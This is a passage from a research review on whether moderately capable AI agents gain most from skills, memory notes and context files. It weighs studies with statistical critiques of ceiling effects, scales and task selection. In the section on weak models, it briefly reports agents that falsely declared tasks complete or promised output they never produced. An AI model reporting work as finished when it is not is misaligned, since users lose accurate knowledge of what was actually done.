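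Separate tasks do not remove the real effect of headroom. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B with and without hundreds of skills. For 75.9% of the skills, the score with the skill was at its ceiling. The gain was then close to 95.4 points minus the unaided score, so it added almost no information beyond the unaided score.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of how ability transfers across languages, checked how much of an effect involving model size came from the ceiling by excluding every model that scored 90% or more in English. The effect shrank from −0.265 to −0.188, so roughly 30% of it came from the ceiling. In a study of the window, excluding these models would remove the receivers most likely to show the falling side, so harder tasks are a better solution.

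### Which measure of ability

Parameter count, unaided score and general benchmark rank can order the same receivers differently. In the three-agent panels of Nilayam and colleagues, Llama-70B gained the most. It was one of the larger receivers by parameter count but had the lowest unaided score on the competition problems, well behind Gemma-12B. Its gain could therefore support either the view that strong receivers benefit most or the view that weak ones do.

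Parameter count contains no test noise and suits comparisons within one model family, where training methods are similar. It is a poor guide across families because a newer small model may outperform an older large one. Developers also do not disclose the size of many commercial models. The unaided score measures ability on the task at hand and determines headroom, but it includes the shared noise. A general benchmark rank avoids that noise and covers commercial models, although it may reflect skills the task does not need.

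A study can also separate model size from starting accuracy statistically. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) compared the gains from optimised prompts with starting accuracy across six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, with and without adjusting for model size. Adjusting for size tests whether higher starting accuracy predicts a larger gain among models of the same size. The paper concludes that the higher starting accuracy of larger models is not enough to produce larger gains.

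### Testing for a rise and a fall

Researchers often test for an inverted U by fitting a curve with a squared term and checking whether that term is significant. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) shows that this method can find a U shape in a logarithmic curve, which flattens but never turns. Simonsohn instead fits one line to the low values and another to the high values, and accepts an inverted U only if the first line rises significantly and the second falls significantly.

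*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) applies the two-lines test to a published claim that workers are most creative with moderate use of AI. A quadratic regression on data from 188 workers had a significant squared term, but the two-lines test gave p = .81. Creativity rose steeply among workers who used AI little, then levelled off. A quadratic curve cannot stay flat, so fitting the steep part made it bend downwards at high values, where there were few workers. Gains that rise quickly among weak receivers and then level off could create a false window in the same way.

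The test also needs standard errors that allow for unequal noise. Simonsohn reports a case where ignoring unequal noise raised the false-positive rate to about 20%. Benchmark scores are unequally noisy because random variation is usually largest near 50% and smallest near 0% and 100%.

The number of receivers a study needs depends on how strongly ability correlates with gain. If the researcher chooses the dividing point in advance and the true correlation is 0.9 on the rising side and −0.9 on the falling side, roughly 16 receivers, eight on each side, give an 80% chance of finding both slopes significant. If the correlations are only 0.7 and −0.7, the study needs about 34. With four receivers on each side, an observed correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant, so the eight models in *SkillForgeBench* could confirm a window only if gain rose and fell almost linearly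 with ability.

Running many tasks on three receivers can show that the middling one gained more than the other two, but not that ability was the reason. Even a successful two-lines test does not rule out the scoring scale as the cause, because if every receiver gains the same amount in logits, the gain in points really does rise and then fall as ability increases. Repeating the analysis in logits would show whether the middling receivers gained more than equal help would produce.

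### Choosing a receiver

A window that comes from the scale can still matter to someone deciding where to use an artefact. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of whether workers exposed to asbestos need special help to stop smoking. The combined effect of smoking and asbestos on lung cancer risk was far smaller than the product of their separate effects, but consistent with their sum. The additive scale suited the decision because it measures the number of extra cases. On that scale, smoking added about as much risk for exposed workers as for others, so a special programme seemed unnecessary.

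If every solved task has the same value, the artefact in the equal-help example is worth most to the middling receiver, which solves 23 more tasks in every 100 with it. But if costs are equal, the strong receiver is still the best choice for a user, because it solves 98% of tasks with the artefact, compared with 73% for the middling one.

If only complete jobs have value, a different receiver gains most from the artefact. Suppose a job consists of ten independent tasks and fails if any task fails. One logit of help on each task raises the strong receiver's chance of finishing the job from 60% to 83%. The middling receiver's chance rises only from 0.1% to 4.4%, so the strong receiver now gains most.

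A researcher comparing artefacts may also prefer the middling receiver because it makes the test more sensitive, even though the artefact helps all three receivers equally. If tasks are equally hard and runs are independent, showing the one-logit effect as clearly as with the middling receiver takes about eight times as many tasks with the strong receiver and more than three times as many with the weak one.

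## Why help stops helping strong models

A percentage scale can make equal help look small for a strong receiver, but it cannot explain why several studies found that strong receivers did worse with an artefact than without it. A strong receiver's gain can disappear because it has few failures left to fix, because the artefact repeats information the receiver already has, or because the artefact draws it away from an approach that would have worked.

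An experimenter can distinguish these causes by comparing uptake and damage with those from a second unaided attempt. The figures below are invented. The uptake and damage columns show how many percentage points each is above the second attempt, and gain is also measured relative to that attempt.

| Cause | Unaided score | Extra uptake | Extra damage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No room left | 95% | 40 | 0 | +2.0 |
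| Artefact repeats known content | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Artefact displaces a better approach | 50% | 5 | 20 | −7.5 |

If a receiver has little or no room left to improve, its uptake stays high, and harder tasks should restore the gain. The score at which room runs out depends on the tasks, and GPT-5.5 has still gained from help with an unaided score of 92.3%. If the artefact is redundant, uptake stays at the retry rate however many tasks the receiver fails. Displacement raises damage and is the only one of the three causes that can make the expected gain negative.

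Two other effects can produce similar figures. A receiver that ignores an artefact has the same uptake as one that could already produce its content, and only a record of the receiver's actions can distinguish the two cases. Extra text can also raise damage by distracting the receiver, even if it contains no alternative approach. Giving the receiver irrelevant text of the same length shows how much of the damage comes from distraction.

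### Notes from earlier runs

In *REM*, Chen and colleagues gave five coding agents notes from earlier runs and tested them on 99 bug-fixing tasks from real software repositories. Each note summarizes one earlier run in about 270 tokens (roughly 200 words) and covers where the bug was, how it arose, how to fix it and how to check the fix. A search over 300 solved runs picks one note for each task. The agent reads the note first, and the note stays in its context for the whole run.

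Two conditions add a longer record of the earlier run's edits and tests when the agent first fails a test. One shows it for a single turn, and the other keeps it until the end. Another condition uses an oracle note, written from the run that the benchmark labels as related to the task. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 99.

| Agent | No memory | Note only | Note, record shown once | Note, record kept | Oracle note |
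|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 26 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 29 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 47 | 43 | 50 |

With only the note, the three agents that scored 31.3% or lower without help gained 4.0, 4.1 and 1.0 points, according to the paper's rounded figures. The two agents that scored above 47% without help lost 2.0 to 9.1 points across the memory conditions. One of them, Opus 4.8, fell from 47.5% to 39.4% with only the note.

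Lack of room for improvement cannot explain these losses. Without memory, Opus 4.8 failed 52 tasks and Sonnet 5 failed 47. Some of those tasks may be beyond any current agent, but a shortage of fixable failures could only reduce the gain to zero, and the same is true of redundancy. Retrieval errors can mislead larger models, but they are unlikely to have caused Opus 4.8's losses, because it still solved five fewer tasks with the oracle note than without memory. Sonnet 5 solved two fewer. Two tasks had no oracle note and counted as failures, which could explain all of Sonnet 5's loss in that condition but not all of Opus 4.8's.

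If the losses are real, that leaves displacement or distraction. Chen and colleagues favour displacement, arguing that a note that orients a middling agent gets in the way of one that would have found the bug by itself. The results for the five agents are totals, so they don't separate uptake from damage. But Opus 4.8 lost eight tasks overall, so it must have failed at least eight of the 47 it had solved. Its damage was therefore at least 17%, including random changes.

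The study's other details do not settle which of the two is responsible. Sonnet 4.5 solved 23 tasks with an irrelevant summary, the same as without memory, but the stronger agents were not tested with one. Opus 4.8's runs averaged 25.6 turns with the note and 24.5 without, whereas they might have become shorter if the note had replaced its own search for the bug. Sonnet 5 lost two tasks with the note alone, five when the record appeared once and nine when it stayed, which may mean that more text did more harm, but Opus 4.8 did not follow this pattern.

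### How much five single runs can show

Each agent in the comparison ran once per condition, and a four-point gain amounts to four tasks. When Chen and colleagues repeated some conditions for Sonnet 4.5, its gain from the note over three runs was 2.0 points, half the gain in the first run.

Another study of coding memory shows that a small sample can mislead. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested whether reminding a small Gemma 4 agent of its last finding helps after earlier parts of its context are gone. On the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without, a gain of 8.3 points. On another 50, it solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without. Over all 98 tasks, the totals were 47 with the reminder and 48 without. Two identical runs without the reminder gave different results on 19% of tasks.

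In the repeated *REM* runs, about 11% of tasks changed result between the memory and no-memory conditions. If between 11% and 19% of tasks change at random, the difference between two runs of 99 tasks has a standard deviation of 3.3 to 4.3 tasks, so a gain of four tasks could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8's loss of eight is 1.9 to 2.4 standard deviations from zero. That would be moderately strong evidence if it were the only comparison, but it is weaker because the loss is one of the two largest changes among 20.

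Repeated losses by the same strong agent are weaker evidence than they seem. Opus 4.8's four memory scores are all compared with the same unaided run, so if that run was lucky, every loss is overstated. Chen and colleagues instead base their claim on which agents gained and which lost. But if a coin toss decided whether each agent gained or lost, five agents would still split, with the weaker ones gaining and the stronger ones losing, one time in eight.

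The study therefore gives suggestive evidence that the window has an upper edge, somewhere between 31% and 47% on these tasks. It gives no evidence of a lower edge, because Haiku 4.5, the weakest agent, gained as many tasks from the note as Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Larger tests of memory

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) used far more runs and found no loss in an agent well above that level. The study ran GPT-6 Luna on 500 bug-fixing tasks, four times without memory and four times with each of four memory set-ups. The agent solved 73.0% of the tasks without memory and stayed within 0.4 points of that score with every set-up. The confidence intervals rule out average losses larger than about 1.6 points.

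An AI judge then examined what the agent did with each piece of memory. Of the 714 pieces the agent acted on, the judge rated 421 as helpful, 16 as harmful, and most of the rest as unclear. The judge saw only what the agent did, not what it would have done without memory, so it could have missed some displacement, though the nearly unchanged scores suggest that it did not miss much.

These results do not directly contradict *REM*, because GPT-6 Luna hardly used its memory. On average, 71.5% to 98.6% of the pieces in a delivery were irrelevant, and the agent ignored between half and four fifths of the relevant ones. Redundancy only partly explains this, because many of the ignored pieces contained information that was new to the agent. Sonnet 4.5, in contrast, referred to 69% of the file and function names in its *REM* notes, and an agent that reads and follows its notes has more opportunity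 to be misled by them.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) selected 111 repository tasks on which a note from earlier work had raised the success rate of a reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then gave the same notes to five other models. Each model attempted every task four times with the note and four times without.

| Model | Unaided score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 55.0 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1 | 0.0 |
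| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 69.8 | +4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.1 | +1.1 |

All five have unaided scores above the level at which help began to lower agents' scores in *REM*, yet none scored lower with help, and the gains do not follow the unaided scores. Every confidence interval includes zero, so small losses remain possible. When four existing memory systems chose the notes instead, 11 of 12 combinations of model and system did not beat the unaided score. The only loss whose confidence interval excluded zero was 5.5 points, for GLM-5, the weakest of the models.

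*VibeMemBench* argues that, on individual tasks, a strong model does worse with help where a weaker one does better. It compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi using the same retrieved notes. In 64 cases the notes helped one model and hurt the other, and in 61 of those they helped the model that had solved the task less often without them.

Chance alone would produce much of this pattern, as it did in the *SkillsBench* runs, because lucky unaided results tend to fall when the test is repeated and unlucky ones tend to rise. Even the useful notes lowered the success rate on 25.7% of the tasks that a model had solved in all four attempts. But a model with a steady 93% chance of solving a task would fail at least one of four new attempts about 25% of the time without any note.

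One of its cases is much harder to attribute to luck. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved a task in all four unaided runs, but in none of the four runs where it was given a 334-line record of another bug. The record led it away from the right part of the code, where it had looked when unaided, to a different file with the kind of code the record described. With a one-line note from another memory system, it still solved the task in all four runs. The displacement pattern therefore appeared in this task only with the long record of the wrong bug.

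### Skills for telecommunications work

A strong model can gain little from written skills overall and still gain a lot when they supply information it lacks. In *SKILLS*, Brett (2026) tested agents on 37 telecommunications jobs, such as investigating an order or ranking network faults. The agents worked through simulated company systems, with and without a skill document that set out the workflow and business rules. Nine of the jobs were complex and depended on rules found only in the document, such as how much weight to give each class of customer.

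| Model | Unaided score | Gain | Complex jobs, unaided | Complex jobs, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 Turbo | 73.0 | +5.4 | 56% | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 67.6 | +13.5 | 44% | 78% |
| Nemotron 120B, minimal reasoning | 67.6 | +10.8 | 44% | 89% |
| Nemotron 120B, standard reasoning | 59.5 | +18.9 | 44% | 78% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 56.8 | +18.9 | 33% | 78% |

GLM-5 Turbo had the highest unaided score and the lowest overall gain. With the skill, it solved eight of the nine complex jobs, up from five, so it repaired at least three of its four failures there. On the other 28 jobs, it solved 23 with or without the skill, although its five failures left room to improve. Its low overall gain therefore seems to reflect a skill that was redundant on those jobs, or that the model couldn't use, more than a lack of room to improve.

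Brett also reports that GLM-5 Turbo scored 25 points lower with the skill in service assurance, where it had scored 100% unaided, and suggests that guidance adds noise for an agent that already knows the right path. Scores in that area move in steps of 25 points, so the drop is probably one job. The model also dropped 25 points in network topology, where it had scored only 25% unaided, so the drops were not limited to areas it had mastered. Every score comes from a single run, and GLM-5 Turbo's totals imply a net gain of two jobs, while its scores by difficulty imply three.

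Strong models may also reject help that they need. Brett observed that reasoning models sometimes replaced the time format required by the skill with the international standard, apparently because the standard looked more correct. Uptake is then as low as it would be for a redundant skill, but the remedy is to make the instruction more explicit rather than remove the skill.

### Known and missing information

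*SkillCenter* (2026) separates missing information from a model's general strength by giving the same models tasks that require information they lack and tasks that don't. On ordinary programming and data tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 93% unaided, 92% with three skills found by keyword search, and 93% with three irrelevant skills of matching length. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 87% to 83% with the retrieved skills and to 84% with the irrelevant ones, so most of its loss came from the extra text.

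On another set of tasks, each answer depended on an arbitrary rule, such as an invented checksum, that appeared only in the relevant skill. All four models tested scored 0% unaided. With the skill, Sonnet 4.6 solved 99% and the others between 72% and 100%. Strong models can evidently still benefit from help that gives them information they lack.

The ordinary tasks are weaker evidence of redundancy, because some of the skills that failed to help Sonnet 4.6 may have been irrelevant. The keyword search looked only at titles and topic areas, and on a third set of tasks it returned off-topic skills even when the right one was in the library.

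Files that describe a software project to coding agents may be redundant, since an agent can often find the same facts by reading the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that such files did not generally raise success rates across several models and agents, and increased costs by over 20% on average. Agents followed the instructions in the files, but overviews of the project did not help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no improvement in correctness, but could rule out only benefits larger than 10 to 15 points.

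### Whether strength makes a model easier to mislead

Displacement would create a general upper edge if it did more damage to stronger models. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) measured damage directly in 15 open models. They interrupted each model's reasoning, inserted part of the same model's reasoning about a different question, and recorded whether it still reached the right answer. The main comparison used problems that all 15 models had solved in all eight unaided attempts, so no model had any headroom and task difficulty could not differ between models.

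AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at mathematics, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly as good at mathematics as AM-Thinking, recovered 87.8% of the time. Across the reported scores, the correlation between ability and recovery is about −0.2 in mathematics and −0.4 in coding, and neither is significant. Training method appears to affect recovery more than ability does. The inserted text was useless by design, so these rates may not apply to a relevant note.

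Evidence from prompts points more towards a model's strength as the cause of harm, but it has its own confounds. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) reports that detailed rules written to improve a Qwen model in a tutoring system pushed stronger models below their original performance. The rules were tuned to the weaker model, so the drop could be due to a poor fit. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* attributes GPT-5's lower scores under detailed constraints to interference with reasoning habits it had already learned, and compares it to an expert who performs worse when made to follow steps consciously. This comparison is only an analogy, because the scores do not measure what happened inside the model.

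Research on teams of agents has found a threshold close to the one in *REM*. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups on six benchmarks and found diminishing returns from coordination once a single agent solved more than about 45% of tasks. *PACE* (2026) objects that high and low starting scores came from different benchmarks and model families, that a bounded scale can create an apparent break, and that teams may gain only because they use more computation.

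*REM* avoids part of this problem because all five agents attempted the same 99 tasks. But all five are Claude models, and the two that lost are newer than two of the three that gained, so ability is hard to separate from changes in how Anthropic trained successive models.

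## Why weak models fail to use help

The capability window has a lower edge only if weak receivers have low uptake or high damage. To use an artefact, a receiver has to notice that it applies, understand what it requires, carry that out and check the result. Moderate weakness at every step can therefore make uptake very low. If a receiver has a 90% chance of completing each step after completing the earlier ones, it completes all four 66% of the time. At 60% per step, that falls to 13%.

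### Opening a skill and following it

Agents often see only a skill's name and a short description at first, and must open the file to read the rest. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded how often six models opened a skill on *SkillsBench*, and had an AI judge decide whether the runs that opened one then followed it. They tried three models as skill writers, each working from the agent's earlier runs, and the table gives the largest of the three gains. "Opened and followed" is the product of the two rates.

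| Model | Unaided score | Opened a skill | Followed it once opened | Opened and followed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 25.1% | 14.2% | 3.6% | +5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 44.6% | 44.2% | 19.7% | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.7 | 96.1% | 35.0% | 33.6% | +1.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5.8 | 79.4% | 60.0% | 47.6% | +15.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 70.0% | +3.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 25.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% | 72.4% | +5.8 |

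Qwen3-32B seldom opened a skill. Qwen3-235B opened one as often as Opus but followed it less than half as often. In one run, Qwen3-32B named the right skill but put the request to open it inside a longer command. The software rejected the command, so the model never received the skill's text. In another run, it opened a skill for turning essays into audiobooks, which lists other speech programs to try if the first one fails. The first one failed, and the model declared the task complete without trying any of the others.

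Weak models also follow a skill less closely as the run goes on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored Qwen3-32B's adherence at 0.52 just after it opened a skill and 0.13 at the end, while Opus's score fell from 0.89 to 0.80. Some of this decline may be a result of failure rather than its cause, because a model whose run breaks down early has little chance to follow the later instructions.

Opus opened and followed a skill 20 times as often as Qwen3-32B, yet both gained 5.8 points, or five of 86 tasks. Gains this small are noisy, but these results show no sign that following skills more often led to larger gains.

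On 500 bug-fixing tasks, Lin and colleagues found what looks like a capability window. With help, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points from an unaided score of 3.6%, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 from 20.7%, and Opus gained 2.6 from 74.2%. In logits, however, the gains are 0.85, 0.94 and 0.14. If Qwen3-32B had gained as many logits as Qwen3-235B, its score would have risen by 5.1 points instead of 4.4. The lower edge of the window in this test therefore comes mostly from the percentage scale, but the upper edge does not.

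### Recognising that a skill applies

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, tested noticing and following separately, using eight models, 79 real skills and 177 tasks. They scored only requirements that a strong model would be unlikely to meet without reading the skill. Trigger is 1 if the model opens the right skill and 0 if it doesn't. Compliance is the weighted share of prescribed steps that it carries out, and boundary is the weighted share of prohibitions that it respects. The combined score is

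Skill-Use = trigger × (0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary)

GPT-5.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best average, 0.613. It opened the right skill on 97.2% of tasks there, compared with 32.4% for GLM-5.1. Once the models had opened the skill, their compliance was almost the same, at 62.5% for GPT-5.5 and 63.8% for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1's low overall score therefore came from failing to recognise that a skill applied.

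The software around the model affects both steps. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GLM-5.1 opened the right skill on 70.6% of tasks, while GPT-5.5's compliance fell to 49.0%. When Han and colleagues put the skill's full text into Codex's starting instructions, the models took up the skill more often but followed it hardly any better. Expanding the library from one skill to ten lowered recognition, mainly because models opened no skill. Expanding it to 30 made little further difference.

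Some models that used skills well also opened them unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 and the Claude Opus models accounted for most of the unnecessary openings on 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but did not need its procedure. The study also shows that a model can be poor at noticing a skill but follow it as well as the leading models do. All eight models are strong by general standards, so the study does not show where truly weak models fail.

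Han and colleagues also compared 779 runs that opened the right skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. Runs with a Skill-Use score below about 0.5 did worse than the unaided runs, and those above it did better. Han and colleagues suggest that a model which adopts a skill's tools or format without finishing the procedure gets neither the skill's result nor the one it would have reached alone. But a run that goes wrong for some other reason will also tend to miss instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that half-followed skills cause the losses. Following a skill more closely doesn't always help, since *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) lists following a skill too rigidly among the ways that skills fail.

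### Instructions that depend on one another

A receiver can follow the most visible instruction in a skill and miss another that governs it. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for processing clinical notes that also requires the agent to delete the notes and session files afterwards. The agent processed the notes but left sensitive files on disk. About 70% of more than 5,000 public skills contained at least one rule of this kind, such as a condition to meet first, a fallback or an exception. On 86 test cases, six models running as coding agents broke such rules up to 70% of the time.

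A checklist that spelled out the dependencies cut violations by 63% on the targeted cases. Evidently, the agents could carry out many of the steps they had missed. But the checklist also included a final verification step, so the improvement may come from better checking as well as better understanding.

*Skill Coverage* (2026) similarly took failed tasks, identified the instructions the agent had not followed, emphasised them in the skill and reran the tasks. Some then succeeded, which suggests that the skill already contained useful knowledge the agent had not applied. Some of these might also have succeeded on a second attempt with the skill unchanged.

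### The skill-adaptation study

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, examined weak receivers in the most detail. They tested seven models on 607 tasks with human-written skills, with and without the skill. The tasks came from *SkillsBench*, from a benchmark of office-document work and from a collection of software developers' requests. The models received the skills directly, so they did not have to search for them. Yang and colleagues grouped the models by their unaided scores:

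- **Weak:** Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-flash
- **Moderate:** GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6
- **Frontier:** GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5

Across all 607 tasks, every model's average gain was small, with no clear pattern across the three tiers. The study's main contrast comes from 103 selected tasks, on which frontier models gained 29.2 points and weak models gained 1.2. On those tasks, GPT-5.6-luna gained 31.1 points and Gemma-4-E4B lost 8.8.

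Yang and colleagues selected a task if the frontier tier gained at least 10 points and its gain exceeded the weak tier's by at least 10 points. If the frontier tier already scored 95% or more unaided, the moderate tier could meet these conditions instead. They dropped tasks on which the weak tier scored 80% or more with the skill. A task where weak models gained as much as the others could not qualify, so the contrast is partly a result of how the tasks were selected.

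Chance makes this worse, because each model ran each task once per condition. Suppose skills had no effect, every task was marked right or wrong, and luck changed each model's result from failure to success on 5% of tasks and from success to failure on another 5%. The main rule would still select about 56 of the 607 tasks, before any were dropped. On those, the frontier models would appear to gain 51 points and the weak models almost nothing. Skills probably did help frontier models on many of the 103 tasks, but the rule would have produced a large contrast even if they had not helped.

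Yang and colleagues later reran the three weak models with the original skills as a baseline for another experiment, and the results give some idea of the bias. Gemma-4-E4B scored 10.4% instead of 2.9%. Its reported loss of 8.8 points implies an unaided score of about 11.7%, so its loss in the rerun was about 1.3 points. The other two models scored within a point of their first results. With the rerun scores, the weak tier's average gain rises from 1.2 points to about 3.2. Yang and colleagues report no such rerun for the frontier models, whose gain the selection would have inflated.

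### Four ways to fail

The selection does not undermine the study's account of how weak models failed, because that account comes from records of what the models did. Yang and colleagues labelled each task by the first visible failure in each weak model's run. They assigned 131 labels to the 103 tasks, since different models could fail the same task in different ways.

The most common type, with 51 labels, was a failure of tool execution, in which the run produced no usable output. Gemma-4-E4B, for example, had to write two set-up files for a payment system. It mistyped the name of a skill, received an error and reloaded the skill. It then ended its turn with a message that the files would follow, but never wrote them. Other runs treated a file format such as xlsx as a callable tool.

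Instruction following accounted for 35 labels. In these runs, the model produced an output but missed requirements in the skill, often meeting one of several constraints and dropping the rest. Another 28 labels were for context management, where the model lost track of its task. It might treat an example from the skill as the user's request, or save the result in the wrong place.

The remaining 17 labels were for verification failures, where the output had every required part but contained an error that the model did not check for. For example, Qwen3.6-flash reported the same wrong distance in five successive attempts at one task. Verification is probably a bigger problem than this count shows, because each label records only the first failure, and a run that stops after two tool calls never gets as far as checking a result.

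In 86% of the weak models' failed runs, the model broke a requirement that the skill stated. Missing information therefore cannot explain most of these failures by itself. But long skills contain many requirements, and a model will often break at least one in a failed run, even if that did not cause the failure. Yang and colleagues do not report the same figure for successful runs or for stronger models' failures, so the 86% does not show how many failures the weak models would have avoided by following the skill more closely.

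### Rewriting skills for weak models

If weak models fail because of how a skill is written, rewriting it should help them. Yang and colleagues turned the four failure types into a fixed guide for rewriting any skill. Under the guide, the rewriting model should separate callable tools from documents, put the user's task and the save location near the top, and give each requirement an action, a target and a completion condition. It should also add a final check that recomputes the result in another way. The rewriting model had access to the task, the skill and the receiver's list of tools, but no record of earlier runs. The table shows the receivers' scores on the 103 tasks.

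| Skill text | Qwen3.6-flash | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | 52.9 | 2.9 | 32.3 | 29.4 |
| Original, rerun | 52.3 | 10.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Rewritten by the receiver itself | 47.6 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Rewritten by GLM-5.3 | 62.6 | 13.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| Rewritten by Kimi-K3 | 61.6 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 38.7 |

Kimi-K3's rewrites raised the three models' scores by 5.1 to 14.1 points over the first run. Gemma-4-E4B gained the most, rising from 2.9% to 17.0%, but its gain is less than half as large when measured against the rerun. Against the rerun, all three models still improved, by 9.3, 6.6 and 6.0 points. Weak models that rewrote their own skills scored lower on average than with the originals.

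One of the original skills, for a planning task, described four functions that did not exist as tools. Gemma-4-E4B treated them as real, worked out a plan by hand and never saved it. Kimi-K3's version of the skill named the tool for writing files and ended with a check that had to print "OK" for each saved plan. With that version, Gemma-4-E4B hit an error, followed the skill's fallback and continued until every plan passed.

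A capable rewriter alone did not help every receiver. When Kimi-K3 was given only a one-sentence instruction to make the skill work for all models, two of the three receivers improved, but Qwen3.5-9B ended slightly below its original score. Using the guide raised scores by 5.1 to 6.0 points over this instruction.

The rewrites may have added help as well as making the original help clearer. Kimi-K3 was given the task, so it could adapt a general skill to that task and supply part of the planning. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that leaked answers, but they did not rule out this added planning. Yang and colleagues also built the guide from the failures of the same three models on the same 103 tasks, so it may work less well for other models or tasks.

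Weak models could use the guide once they saw how they had failed. In another experiment, each model attempted a task, read a record of its run and the checker's output, revised the skill and tried again, for five rounds. All seven models, including four that had played no role in building the guide, finished 2.0 to 5.1 points higher with it than without it. If the guide made no difference, all seven would finish higher by chance only one time in 128. On the 17 tasks with verification failures, the guide added 10.4 points in this experiment, compared with 0.3 when Kimi-K3 rewrote the skills without seeing any runs. A weak model's failure to check its work may therefore be hard to predict from the skill's text alone.

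Stronger models improved more over the five rounds. With the guide, Gemma-4-E4B rose 4.3 points from 10.4%, and Kimi-K2.5 rose 18.8 points from 61.2%. The difference remains when the gains are measured in logits, at 0.40 and 0.93. But each model used revisions it had written itself, so Kimi-K2.5 may have written better revisions, used them better, or both. Some failures also persisted after the skill stated the right procedure. In several runs, the model corrected a script but never reran it.

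### How much of the lower edge is in the writing

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Skill Transfer*, because they did not select tasks on which weak models did badly. They took published skills for spreadsheets, financial documents and data analysis, and gave each one unchanged to strong and weak agents. The strong agents gained 1.3 to 8.5 points in all five of their tests, while the weak agents lost 6.0 to 12.0 points in six of their eight. The strong agents' gains were expected, because Lan and colleagues chose skills that already worked for them, but the set-up did not require the weak agents to lose.

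Low uptake alone cannot produce losses like these. On the data-analysis tasks, Qwen3.5-2B solved 29 of 150 unaided and 11 with the skill. With the skill, it failed at least 18 of the 29 tasks it had solved unaided, so the damage rate was at least 62%. This rate includes random changes.

Lan and colleagues argue that strong agents silently add steps that a skill leaves out, such as inspecting a file first or reopening it afterwards. A weak model that imitates only the other steps may still fail. When GPT-5.4-mini used the original spreadsheet skill, its sequence of steps became much more like that of GPT-5.4, the strong agent, but it solved 17 fewer of the 200 tasks than it had unaided.

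Lan and colleagues added the missing steps by comparing the two agents' runs on 20 or fewer training tasks. They revised the skill over several rounds and kept the version that did best on 30 other tasks. The revised skills raised the weak agents' scores by 4.7 to 23.0 points over the originals on test tasks that the rewriter had not seen. One revised spreadsheet skill also raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 44.4% to 69.2% on a separate set of questions about tables. Better-written skills can therefore help weak agents on tasks other than those used to write them.

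Much of that improvement only undid harm. Compared with working without a skill, the weak agents gained 1.5 to 8.7 points in seven of the eight tests. The exception was GPT-4.1-mini on spreadsheets, which rose from 15.5% without a skill to 48.5% with one.

The revised skills also helped the strong agent. The spreadsheet skill revised for GPT-5.4-mini raised that model's score by 3.5 points over its unaided score and GPT-5.4's by 22.3. The version revised for GPT-4.1-mini raised the weak model's score by 33.0 points and the strong one's by 17.5. Clearer instructions can therefore narrow or widen the gap between weak and strong models. Lan and colleagues conclude that rewriting can fix omitted steps but can do little when the weak model cannot perform them.

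There is also no simple rule for matching help to a model's level. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, wrote the same principles for simulated household tasks at three levels of detail and gave them to four Qwen3 models. The 4B model did best with the middle version, and the 14B and 32B models did best with the most detailed one. The 8B model did best without any of them, apparently because the added procedure disrupted short sequences of actions that already worked.

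Yu and colleagues then searched for the best wording of the skills for each model. The tailored skills raised the 8B model from 32.1% unaided to 57.9%, so it could use skills despite its earlier losses. The four models, from smallest to largest, gained 14.3, 25.8, 26.4 and 29.3 points over their unaided scores. Even with tailored skills, the smallest model gained the least, both in points and in logits (0.80, compared with 1.21 for the largest).

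## Task difficulty and the amount of help

Whether help raises a receiver's score depends on the tasks as much as on the receiver. One model may solve a benchmark's easy tasks alone, need help with others, and fail the hardest even with help. GLM-5 Turbo, for example, gained from its telecommunications skill only on the complex jobs. A capability window therefore depends on both the receiver and the task, and the same model can be above it on easy tasks and below it on hard ones. The claim that moderately capable models gain most means little unless the tasks are specified.

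### The zone of proximal development

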